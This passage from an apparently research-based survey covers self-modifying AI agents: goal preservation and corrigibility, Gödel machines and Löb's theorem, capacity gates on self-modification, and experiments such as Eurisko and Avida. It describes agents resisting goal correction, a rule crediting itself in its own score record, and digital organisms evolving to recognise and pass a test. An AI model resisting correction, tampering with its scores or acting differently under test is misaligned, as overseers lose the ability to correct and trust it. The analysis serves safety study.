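In the other experiment, reported in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), the researchers gave coding agents short value statements and had them improve programs for six tasks over 15 rounds. Agents told to value openness to change scored higher than agents with no stated values, and agents told to value conservation scored lower. In these runs the researchers restored the statement before every round. When they let the agents revise it, agents that started with the best-performing values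 scored lower than before, those that started with the worst-performing values scored higher, and the gap narrowed.

An agent that protected its assigned values would presumably have kept the gap. But the agents were allowed to revise the statement, and they may have treated it as advice on how to work rather than a goal. Scores alone also can't show which values they moved towards.

### When the preserved goal is wrong

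A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the software-writing agent's goal omits something important, and its makers want to replace it. If the corrected agent would score only 0.2 a step by the old goal, the present agent values the correction at 2 and staying the same at 6. It would therefore give up any value below 4 to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance among the drawbacks of realistic agents. They add that an agent designed to learn its goal gradually would want to stop the learning, because any later goal is worse by the standard of its present one. It might also stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers its expected score, and so it might never discover that its picture of the world is wrong.

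Self-modification can also stop correction from working even when the agent doesn't resist it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how changes that improve an agent's performance now can conflict with the conditions it needs to learn later. For example, an agent might expand its own capacity so far that it could memorise a few hundred corrections without drawing a general lesson from them. It would accept every correction but still repeat the mistake in the next unfamiliar case.

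One response is to design the goal so that the agent has no reason to resist changes to it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal that places no value on its own preservation into a corrigible version, under which the agent accepts updates. It proves that the agent can otherwise act as it would have under the original goal, if the world responds to both versions in the same way except for the chance that the goal survives. The result extends to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but they must observe their own goal completely, which today's trained models may be unable to do.

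Accepting updates also removes the protection that Omohundro described. An agent that lets its makers correct its goal might also let the arsonist change it, unless there is a reliable way to tell them apart. And if the makers base their corrections on customer ratings, the goal can drift toward whatever customers rate highly.

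## What an agent can prove about its rewritten self

In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agents that kept their goals could foresee what each possible successor would do. A real program can't rely on such foresight, but it might be able to prove that a successor will behave as intended. A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, including rewrites many generations ahead. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine around this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

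### How the Gödel machine decides

The machine starts with two programs. One acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Its designers also supply axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. These describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a utility function u, typically the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present step t until its life ends at step T:

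u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The machine then repeats these steps:

1. The proof searcher runs a short program that writes a candidate rewrite and tries to build a proof about it. The program can add only axioms, observations and valid inferences to the proof.
2. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a target theorem, which has the form u(switch to the rewrite) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).
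3. If it does, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
4. If it doesn't, the search continues.

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes any gains from better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit an hour and has 1,000 hours left. A candidate rewrite would raise this to 1.2 units an hour but delete the proof searcher. Installing it would take ten hours, during which the machine would earn nothing. Switching is worth 990 × 1.2 = 1,188 units, more than the 1,000 from never changing. But suppose another 100 hours of searching would produce a rewrite that earns 1.5 units an hour and also takes ten hours to install. Continuing to search is then worth 100 + 890 × 1.5 = 1,435 units, so the machine should reject the first candidate.

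Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for its searcher to find another. He calls this global optimality, though the comparison is only with what this searcher might produce later. Consistent axioms can also be false. If they misdescribed a company's customers, for example, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

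If its axioms were true, the machine could never lower its expected utility by rewriting itself. It could replace its utility function, but only with one that was better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts a rewrite if it is no worse than carrying on. The code of such a machine could wander forever among equally good programs, a kind of random drift, but its expected utility would not fall.

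### Why useful proofs are rare

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic and a computable list of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. The Gödel machine must therefore miss some real improvements, however long it searches for proofs. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and goals for which the machine never proves that any rewrite is worth making.

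A proof that exists may also take too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives less to longer ones. If the programming language has ten instructions and the shortest program that writes the needed proof is 20 instructions long, the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The method is optimal in a technical sense because this factor stays the same as problems become harder, but the factor is far too large for practical use. The machine could reduce it by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile.

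Most improvements to a product like the coding assistant also depend on facts about people, such as whether customers will understand a shorter explanation, which cannot be proved from arithmetic alone. The Gödel machine can learn from trials by using observations and probability theory in its proofs. But its axioms must then include assumptions about how likely various environments were before the trials, and its conclusions depend on those assumptions.

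Schmidhuber answers that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, people can't do much either. But engineers regularly adopt changes without proof because the changes worked in trials. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on testing instead of proof.

### Löb's theorem

A rewrite of the proof searcher raises a further difficulty, because its value depends on what the new searcher will prove and do. Schmidhuber says that later rewrites can't be destructive, since the proof of the first rewrite must already account for them. The first proof must therefore establish a lot about what a future prover will conclude. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such a proof can establish.

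Let T be a formal system with basic arithmetic and a computable list of axioms, and let □P mean that T proves the statement P. It would seem harmless for T to prove □P → P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can vouch for a possible proof of P only when it can prove P anyway. The argument uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

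1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's methods provide a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if T proves S, then P".
3. Within T, suppose □S. Then T proves □S → P, because that is equivalent to S. T also proves □S, because it can check the proof of S. Together these give □P. So T proves □S → □P.
4. Combining this with the first step, T proves □S → P.
5. But that is equivalent to S, so T proves S. Since T now has a proof of S, it also proves □S, and from the fourth step it proves P.

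If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words, that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve an equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequence for self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property tiles if agents that have it build only successors that also have it, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, when all the agents share the same axioms, an agent can trust another if it can prove that the other's conclusions will all be true.

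Suppose the coding assistant takes an action b only after T proves Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. A proposed successor follows the same rule with the same T but searches for proofs faster, so it takes b only if T proves Safe(b). To conclude from this that b is safe, the present version needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which says that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T also proves Safe(b).

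The present version can't prove that deleting a customer's database is safe, presumably because it is unsafe, so it can't prove that a successor's proof of this would be trustworthy either. Nor can it show that T, the proof system both versions use, contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that T fails to prove even one would show that T is consistent, which T can't do. The present version could check every action in advance, or limit the successor to so few proofs that it can check them all itself. Either would remove much of the reason for building a successor that can find proofs its predecessor can't.

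The obstacle may affect one of Schmidhuber's own examples. He suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of making part of its proof searcher twice as fast. It might be able to if the time saved goes to the program that acts on the world. But if the benefit is finding rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that the rewrites its searcher accepts are improvements, and that again requires a proof in T that what T proves is true.

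An agent that obeys its proof rule will therefore reject good successors, so it will stagnate rather than drift. The danger is that its designers will find this intolerable and loosen the rule. They might, for example, add an axiom to T that everything provable from T's axioms, including the new one, is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would then prove every statement, and the agent would approve any action.

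### Partial remedies and what they cost

A safe way to add trust is in layers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. Each generation gives up one layer, so an assistant that rewrites itself every night would need to start with T₃₆₅ to last a year. The loss may not matter much for ordinary engineering, where T₀ could be enough to prove almost everything the assistant needs. But the chain ends eventually, and no successor can have a stronger logic than its predecessor.

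Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, showed that the chain need not end if each theory has to prove only that the next is consistent, and constructed an infinite sequence of true theories that do this. But consistency guarantees the truth of only some of what a theory proves. If a consistent theory proves that a program will never send a delete command, the program never will, because the theory could verify any such command by checking a finite computation, and would then contradict itself. If the theory proves that a program will eventually finish its work, the program might still run for ever.

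Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They argue that an agent can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because an agent that could would be just as intelligent as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms. Standard expected utility theory doesn't describe such reasoning because it assumes the agent can work out the consequences of every option. Formal proof can model general reasoning, though Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to rely on proof alone.

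Agents that reason in probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to them, but Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would keep their properties. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Such agents give up certainty, so one that is nearly sure of a successor can still be wrong.

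People can also approve a successor from outside. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but a mathematician can still have good reasons to believe T's axioms. A company that trusts those axioms could let the assistant adopt a faster searcher that uses the same T and proof checker. The company would then be relying on its own judgement of T, as it already did with the founder.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

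Ellen's case against control draws on a different limit, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning what output it returns for each input, or whether it runs forever instead. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no single procedure can always finish and correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. A procedure can still decide facts about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

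For example, let S contain every function that returns a delete command for at least one input. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program computes a function in S. For any program P and input x, we could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns a delete command only if P finishes. We could then use the checker on Q to find out whether P finishes on x. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program finishes, so the checker can't exist.

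A company can do without such a checker by requiring every proposed version to come with a proof that it never returns a delete command, and rejecting any version without one. If the proof checker works, this test rejects every unsafe program, along with some safe ones. The company can also put any program P inside a fixed wrapper that blocks every delete command. As long as P can't modify or bypass the wrapper, the combined program never returns a delete command, so nobody has to determine what P itself would do.

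Real computers also have limited memory. A program that runs alone on a machine with a fixed number of possible states must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a checker could in principle follow it until it did. This is hopeless in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. But the obstacle here is the amount of computation needed, which Rice's theorem doesn't measure. Schmidhuber similarly dismisses the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem as irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime.

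Rice's theorem therefore gives little support to the argument that AI can't be controlled. It gives no reason to think that an AI able to survive in a changing world must be impossible to restrict and check. Ellen has a better argument about the property to be checked, because a wrapper can recognise a delete command, but nobody has written a test that recognises every output likely to harm people.

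### Learning that outruns the evidence

An agent might make only changes that provably increase its utility and still lose any guarantee that it can learn. This is the problem that Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, set out to analyse. They divide a learner into five parts:

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on the learning guarantee |
|---|---|---|
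| Algorithmic | A new training method or stopping rule | Can't create a guarantee if the range of predictors is too large |
| Representational | A wider range of predictors to choose from | Determines directly whether a guarantee is possible |
| Architectural | Extra layers, or a separate planner | Matters through the predictors it makes available |
| Substrate | A move to different hardware | None between equally powerful kinds of machine, but a fixed small memory can destroy the guarantee |
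| Metacognitive | A new rule for accepting changes | Can keep the range of predictors within a limit, or let it grow |

This guarantee is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. It means that some fixed number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor nearly as good as the best one available. Whether such a number exists depends on the capacity of the set of available predictors. Wang and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way.

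Suppose the coding assistant is predicting which code changes a customer will accept, and can use only rules of the form "accepts any change shorter than L lines". L can be set to accept or reject a single 10-line change. But no value of L accepts a 50-line change and rejects a 10-line one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the assistant can instead use any list of accepted changes as its rule, it can match any record of past decisions, however arbitrary. The VC dimension is then infinite, and a rule's perfect match with the record gives no assurance that it will predict the next decision correctly.

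In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the combined set of all predictors the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. The 2025 version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each successive set separately, which isn't enough. A set containing one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move through an endless series of such sets may be able to match any data.

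Without a limit on capacity, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee learning in every case, even when one of the available predictors is perfect. An agent can reach this state through changes that each look like improvements. In one of the paper's results, the agent's utility includes a small bonus for capacity, and there is always a change that raises capacity without worsening the agent's fit to its current data. Each such change provably increases utility, so the agent keeps accepting them and its capacity grows without end. The proof rule works as intended, but the utility function doesn't include the ability to learn.

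Wang and colleagues propose to prevent this with two gates that every change must pass. First, the changed agent must stay within a collection of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K, which the designers fix before looking at a set of test examples. Second, the change must reduce the measured error on those examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the real improvement the designers require.

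For example, if ε is two percentage points and τ is one, the measured error has to fall by at least five points. If it falls from 20% to 15%, the old version's true error was at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the true error fell by at least the required one point. Because every accepted change must achieve this, an agent whose true error starts at 20% can make at most 15 changes if the best predictor in the collection has an error of 5%. The chance that the guarantee fails doesn't increase with each change, because ε applies to every predictor in the collection at once.

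The test set may have to be very large, since ε is roughly proportional to the square root of (K + ln(1/δ)) / n, where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With K at 100, δ at 5% and a constant of proportionality of 1, reducing ε to two percentage points would take about 260,000 examples. In numerical experiments, agents with both gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without them kept changing and got worse at predicting new data.

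An agent that exceeds the capacity limit loses a guarantee that covers all possible data, but it may still learn well. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory suggests, because real data have helpful patterns.

The guarantee also requires independent examples from a source that doesn't change. The coding assistant breaks this condition whenever its behaviour affects which customers stay and what they ask for. Sengupta (2026) observes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that a self-evolving agent produces its own data, evaluator and range of possible predictors. Sengupta's design freezes the main model and lets the agent change only a small adapter and the surrounding program. Each change needs a certificate that counts against a fixed error budget.

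When there are many decisions, it matters to limit the total chance of error. If each nightly check had an independent 0.1% chance of admitting a bad change, the chance of admitting at least one in a year would be about 31%. A company could keep the total below 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and halving the allowance for each later change. But each change would then need stronger evidence than the last, and eventually the company might not be able to collect enough to approve anything.

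Both gates fail if the agent can rewrite them. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gates stay fixed, that something outside the agent enforce them, or that every change to them provably keep the same limit on capacity. They acknowledge that whatever protects the gates may itself need protection, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. A fixed gate stops the regress that Ellen described, but it can't be improved.

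Even a learner that stays within the limit may become harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight. This can happen without its range of predictors growing. To rule it out, the designers would have to require the agent to also prove that it will stay responsive to correction.

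### What lies outside the proof

Proofs can limit drift, but only relative to a formal specification of what the program should do and a model of the machine and world it runs in. If a coding assistant must prove that no successor will ever send a delete command without permission, and both the model and the proof are correct, that behaviour can't drift, though everything else about the assistant still can.

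A specification may leave out things that people care about. A successor could obey a rule against deleting files and still replace a file's contents with blank lines. The designers could add a rule against this once they thought of it, but no proof can show that they have thought of everything. A proof also does not stop external selection from favouring the most flattering of several verified versions.

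The model of the world can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, as when the permission rules changed for the access-control program that Zhang and colleagues built. A proof that the program was safe under the old rules would have remained mathematically valid, but it would not have shown that the program was safe under the new ones. Because hardware can fail, Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. A change to the system's own improvement procedure may also invalidate earlier verification results, as Pu and colleagues note.

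The checking may also go wrong. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, lists faulty verification software, inconsistent logic and mistakes by the people in charge as possible causes. He cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, which he says received invalid guarantees because people made errors during verification. The rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 and broke up after its higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. Bukatin thinks researchers gave the Löbian obstacle too much attention, since it is only one of many reasons a proof can't provide absolute safety. He would still use proofs where feasible, along with tests, checks while the program runs, and a gradual introduction of each change that leaves some older copies running unchanged.

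## Experiments with small self-modifying programs

Researchers can also experiment with small self-modifying programs. Many are only a few dozen instructions long, so a researcher can read all of the code and trace where each instruction came from. But most of them change by random mutation or simple rules, while a language model can read a program and plan a revision. A result is likely to carry over to larger systems only if it doesn't depend on how the programs change or on their being short.

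### The rule that took credit

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, used its rules of thumb to look for new ideas. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored rules in the same format as other concepts, so a rule that could alter concepts could also alter rules. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000 and a note of who or what had created it. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every note named Lenat at first, but more and more of them came to name the rule that had produced the concept.

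One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which gave it very high fitness even though it was useless. He found this kind of self-crediting hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he put there. He finally moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Wang and colleagues likewise require that an agent's gates stay fixed.

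The result with H59 required only that its score depend on a record and that it have permission to write in that record. Neither condition depends on the program's size, so the result should carry over to larger programs. The coding assistant would be in the same position if it kept the log that the company uses to calculate its ratings.

Another rule in Eurisko was to delete every rule that a machine had written. When Eurisko began to apply it, this rule was luckily among the first it deleted. If it had started with other rules, it might have destroyed much of what it had learned.

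Eurisko also exploited a scoring system it couldn't edit. Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program fought simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into new design rules. It won in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

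Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win, but he expected little of it to apply to real ships. If the Navy had used the game to choose designs, the same search would have produced fleets suited to the game's rules.

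These results don't show what Eurisko would have become if left alone. It ran for 1,300 hours on the fleets, and after every twelve hours or so Lenat removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

When Eurisko changed its own control code, the result was always a bug. Lenat observed that a large program is so finely balanced that almost any random change breaks it. Changes worked far better when the code consisted of short pieces with known purposes. In a separate simulation of evolving animals, random mutation produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid when learned rules suggested which traits to change together. A language model that can read a long program and test its edits has less trouble with such bugs, so Eurisko's failures at rewriting itself are a poor guide to what current systems can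 do.

### Parasites and a test that failed

Eurisko kept its own scores, but Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's system, had none. Ray wrote one program that could copy itself, let its descendants mutate, and had them compete for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that symbiosis and parasitism appeared. The programs could use nearby memory, and *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) notes that the parasites fed off other self-replicators. A program that uses its neighbour's copying instructions doesn't need to carry its own, so it is shorter and quicker to copy.

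Nobody rewarded parasitism in Tierra, and it was an advantage only because memory and processor time were scarce. It also required programs that copied themselves without permission and could use one another's code. The coding assistant's versions can't copy themselves without permission, because the company makes all the copies. Parasites like Tierra's are therefore more relevant to escaped systems than to a product under its maker's control.

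Avida, a later system, also starts from a handwritten program that copies itself. Programs that carry out certain calculations get extra running time, so experimenters partly determine what selection favours.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how organisms in this system evolved to get past a test. Charles Ofria, one of the co-authors, wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate without their also getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

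Ofria had tested every mutant with the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the calculations that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow and passing the test, and it could still use them to copy itself faster later. Ofria finally stopped copying rates from increasing by measuring them in the main environment and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

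This required no planning, because the test deleted mutants that were fast during the test and left those whose speed depended on where they were. The same thing could happen in any system where the test differs from ordinary use and some versions respond to the difference. Here such a response had to arise by random mutation, but a language model may already be able to recognise a test, and may do so from much subtler signs. Ofria's last remedy should also work in such systems, but it relies on measuring behaviour in actual use, which is too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

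Lehman and colleagues chose 32 surprising stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that selection can defeat a careful experimenter's test, but not how often this happens.

### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues described an effect in Avida that they called survival of the flattest. When mutations are frequent, an organism that copies itself more slowly can replace a faster one if mutations do less harm to its offspring.

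The name comes from picturing each possible program as a point on a landscape, with its fitness as the height. A fast but fragile program is on a narrow peak, so most of its mutated offspring land on the low ground around it, while a slower but sturdier program is on a broad plateau, where its offspring are nearly as fit as it is.

Harris gives a formula for this before turning to his tree of self-designing programs. Suppose programs can vary in d independent ways, or dimensions. Let σ be the typical size of a mutation in each dimension, s the width of the peak, and ν the ratio σ²/s². If the highest fitness is f, a population that has settled around the peak grows each generation by a factor of:

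λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

For a peak of height 10 with a ratio of 0.5 in ten dimensions, the square root is 1.5, so the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Raising the fraction to the fifth power and multiplying by 10 gives a growth factor of 0.31. For a plateau of height 2 with a ratio of 1/12, the fraction is 0.75 and the growth factor is 0.47. The plateau therefore outcompetes the peak, even though it is only about two and a half times as wide and a fifth as high.

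Both factors are below 1, so on these figures alone both groups would shrink. In Harris's model, other things, such as the supply of resources, determine the total size of the population, and the growth factors determine only each group's share. The ratio of the plateau's share to the peak's rises by about 52% a generation, so if the plateau began with 1% of the population, it would have about half after eleven generations.

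The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions and the size of the mutations:

| Case | Growth on the peak | Growth on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| One dimension | 7.07 | 1.73 |
| Ten dimensions, with σ² cut to a tenth | 3.28 | 1.27 |

With the original mutations, the peak wins in up to seven dimensions and the plateau in eight or more. A mutation is more likely to damage something when there are more ways to vary. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction.

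A similar trade-off appeared when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran self-copying programs on one long strip of memory. The processor started at random points, and starting partway through a program usually caused an error. The programs that spread tended to have long stretches of idle code in front. The idle code reduced how many copies they could make, but it probably protected them from these errors.

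Harris doesn't apply the formula to self-designing AI, because the formula assumes undirected mutation, so the growth factors shouldn't carry over. But traits that survive rewriting may still have an advantage. For example, an instruction to ask before deleting files might appear once in the coding assistant's file, where one careless edit could remove it. A bad habit that had spread to fifty saved skills would survive many edits. Over a long series of rewrites, the habit could last longer than the instruction, even if customers slightly preferred versions that asked.

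### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and the designers of Avida supplied the first self-copying program for their systems, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random bytes. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, or epoch, they paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited time and separated the two halves. Because a program's instructions and data were the same bytes, a running program could overwrite itself or its partner. They did not use a fitness function, which is a formula for scoring programs and choosing which to keep.

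In about 40% of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partners took over the population within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole population, because thousands of near-identical programs compress to a smaller size than random ones.

They then tried to find out where the self-copying programs, or replicators, came from. When they ran the experiment for only 128 epochs, a takeover happened in 3 of 1,000 runs. When they planted a handwritten replicator at the start, a takeover happened in 22% of runs, so probably only about one unplanted population in seventy had a working replicator at the start or produced one almost at once. Random mutation wasn't necessary, since about half the runs ended in a takeover even with no mutation and a fixed order of pairings. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified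 themselves and one another.

Two years later, an overlapping team qualified that conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector that could recognise a replicator before it spread. The detector ran a candidate program beside random bytes several times in succession and checked how much of the program reappeared in the copies. The team could then count how many programs each method had to check to find the first replicator.

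| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs modifying one another | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction found replicators faster than blind sampling, but much more slowly than sampling from a better mix of bytes. The mix mattered more than mutation itself. When Knierim and colleagues mutated one byte in a hundred at each step, they needed about 4 million programs to find a replicator with the better mix and 440 million with all bytes equally likely. People who knew the language chose the better mix, although the choice was simple.

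Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, because a program that never runs beside another can't copy itself over it. In a further experiment, the team cancelled any interaction that combined copied fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators kept appearing but didn't take over. The conditions that produce a harmful program can therefore differ from those that let it spread, and a limit on copying may contain such a program even if it doesn't stop it from appearing.

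Whether replicators arise spontaneously depends on how short they can be. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which a replicator needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared in SUBLEQ or the variant after billions of executions. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 25 bytes, so even if a great many of them are replicators, one is unlikely to arise by chance. Yet when the researchers planted a replicator in either language, it often took over quickly.

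A modern AI model takes up billions of bytes, so nobody should expect a self-copying one to arise from random changes. It would have to come from a system that can already copy files and start programs, but it would not need a fitness function to spread. As Ellen argues, selection can begin without anyone setting a criterion. In these experiments, it began because every program could overwrite its neighbours and nothing was in place to prevent this.

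### Undoing changes that don't pay

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm was an early attempt to reverse self-modifications automatically. Unlike his later Gödel machine, it needs no proof that a change will help. The learner makes the change, measures the results and restores its old code if they are poor. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) tested the algorithm on several learners.

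The algorithm keeps a stack, a list from which a program always removes the latest entry first. Before the learner changes part of its policy, it saves the old part on the stack. The stack also holds tags, which record the time and the total reward so far and mark where each batch of changes begins. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, t′ the time of the latest tag, and t″ the time of the tag before it, or zero if there is none. At each evaluation, the algorithm keeps the latest batch only if:

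(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

Reward must have come in faster since the latest batch began than since the previous one began. If it hasn't, the algorithm restores the saved parts, removes the tag and applies the same test to the batch before it.

Suppose a learner has earned 100 units when it begins batch A at hour 100, and 300 units when it begins batch B at hour 200. At hour 300 it has 450. It has earned 1.5 units an hour since B began but 1.75 since A began, so the algorithm undoes B. It then keeps A, because 1.75 is higher than the learner's lifetime average of 1.5. If the total at hour 300 had been 550, the rates would have been 2.5 since B, 2.25 since A and about 1.8 overall, and the algorithm would have kept both batches.

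The comparison always runs up to the present, so an early change also gets credit for later improvements that it made possible. Every surviving batch is tested again at later evaluations and can still be removed. But changes in the same batch are kept or removed together, so a harmful one can survive alongside a useful one.

The clearest evidence that undoing changes helps comes from a maze in which the learner had to find increasingly distant goals. It learned by making the instructions in its successful programs more probable. When it carried its learning from one set of goals to the next, it needed 873,000 steps with the undoing algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes remained with the algorithm and 996 without it. In one case the learner had become too specialised in reaching the fifth goal. After a long period with too little reward, the algorithm undid some of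 this specialisation, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

In another experiment, the learner's program contained the instructions for modifying itself. It learned to compute a series of increasingly complicated formulas and made about 500,000 self-modifications along the way, only about 200 of which remained at the end. Two simulated agents with a similar design learned to fetch keys and open doors for each other, and their average time to reach a goal fell by a factor of 60.

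The method doesn't depend on the programs being small. A company could put earlier prompts or sets of weights on a stack in the same way, if it could store them. But every change must be recorded on the stack. Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an agent whose policy can change only through its own self-modifications, and an engineer's unrecorded edit would break that condition.

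The test also relies on a single history, with no frozen copy of the learner for comparison. If customers happen to become more generous just after a bad change, the reward rises and the change survives. If the work gets harder just after a good change, the algorithm may undo it. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

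The learner can also influence when the evaluations happen. Schmidhuber and colleagues allowed this because a useful change may take time to improve results. In one design, the learner could choose how many more rewards to wait for before the next test, up to a limit. They note that the learner could use this to delay both evaluation and the restoration of its old policy. Without the limit, it would effectively control when its changes could be undone.

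Above all, the reward has to be right, because the test uses only reward and time. If Eurisko had treated worth as its reward, H59 would have passed the test easily. If the coding assistant removed its own flattery and its ratings fell, the algorithm would restore the flattery.

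## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Language models avoid many of the bugs that defeated Eurisko's attempts to change its control code, so researchers can now build agents that still work after rewriting their own code. Most of these systems combine internal computation, in which the model writes new versions of the agent, with external selection, in which a fixed test determines which versions have successors.

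### An improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, the researchers had it revise itself. They scored each improver by how well other programs performed after it had revised them. In each round, the current improver produced the one used in the next round.

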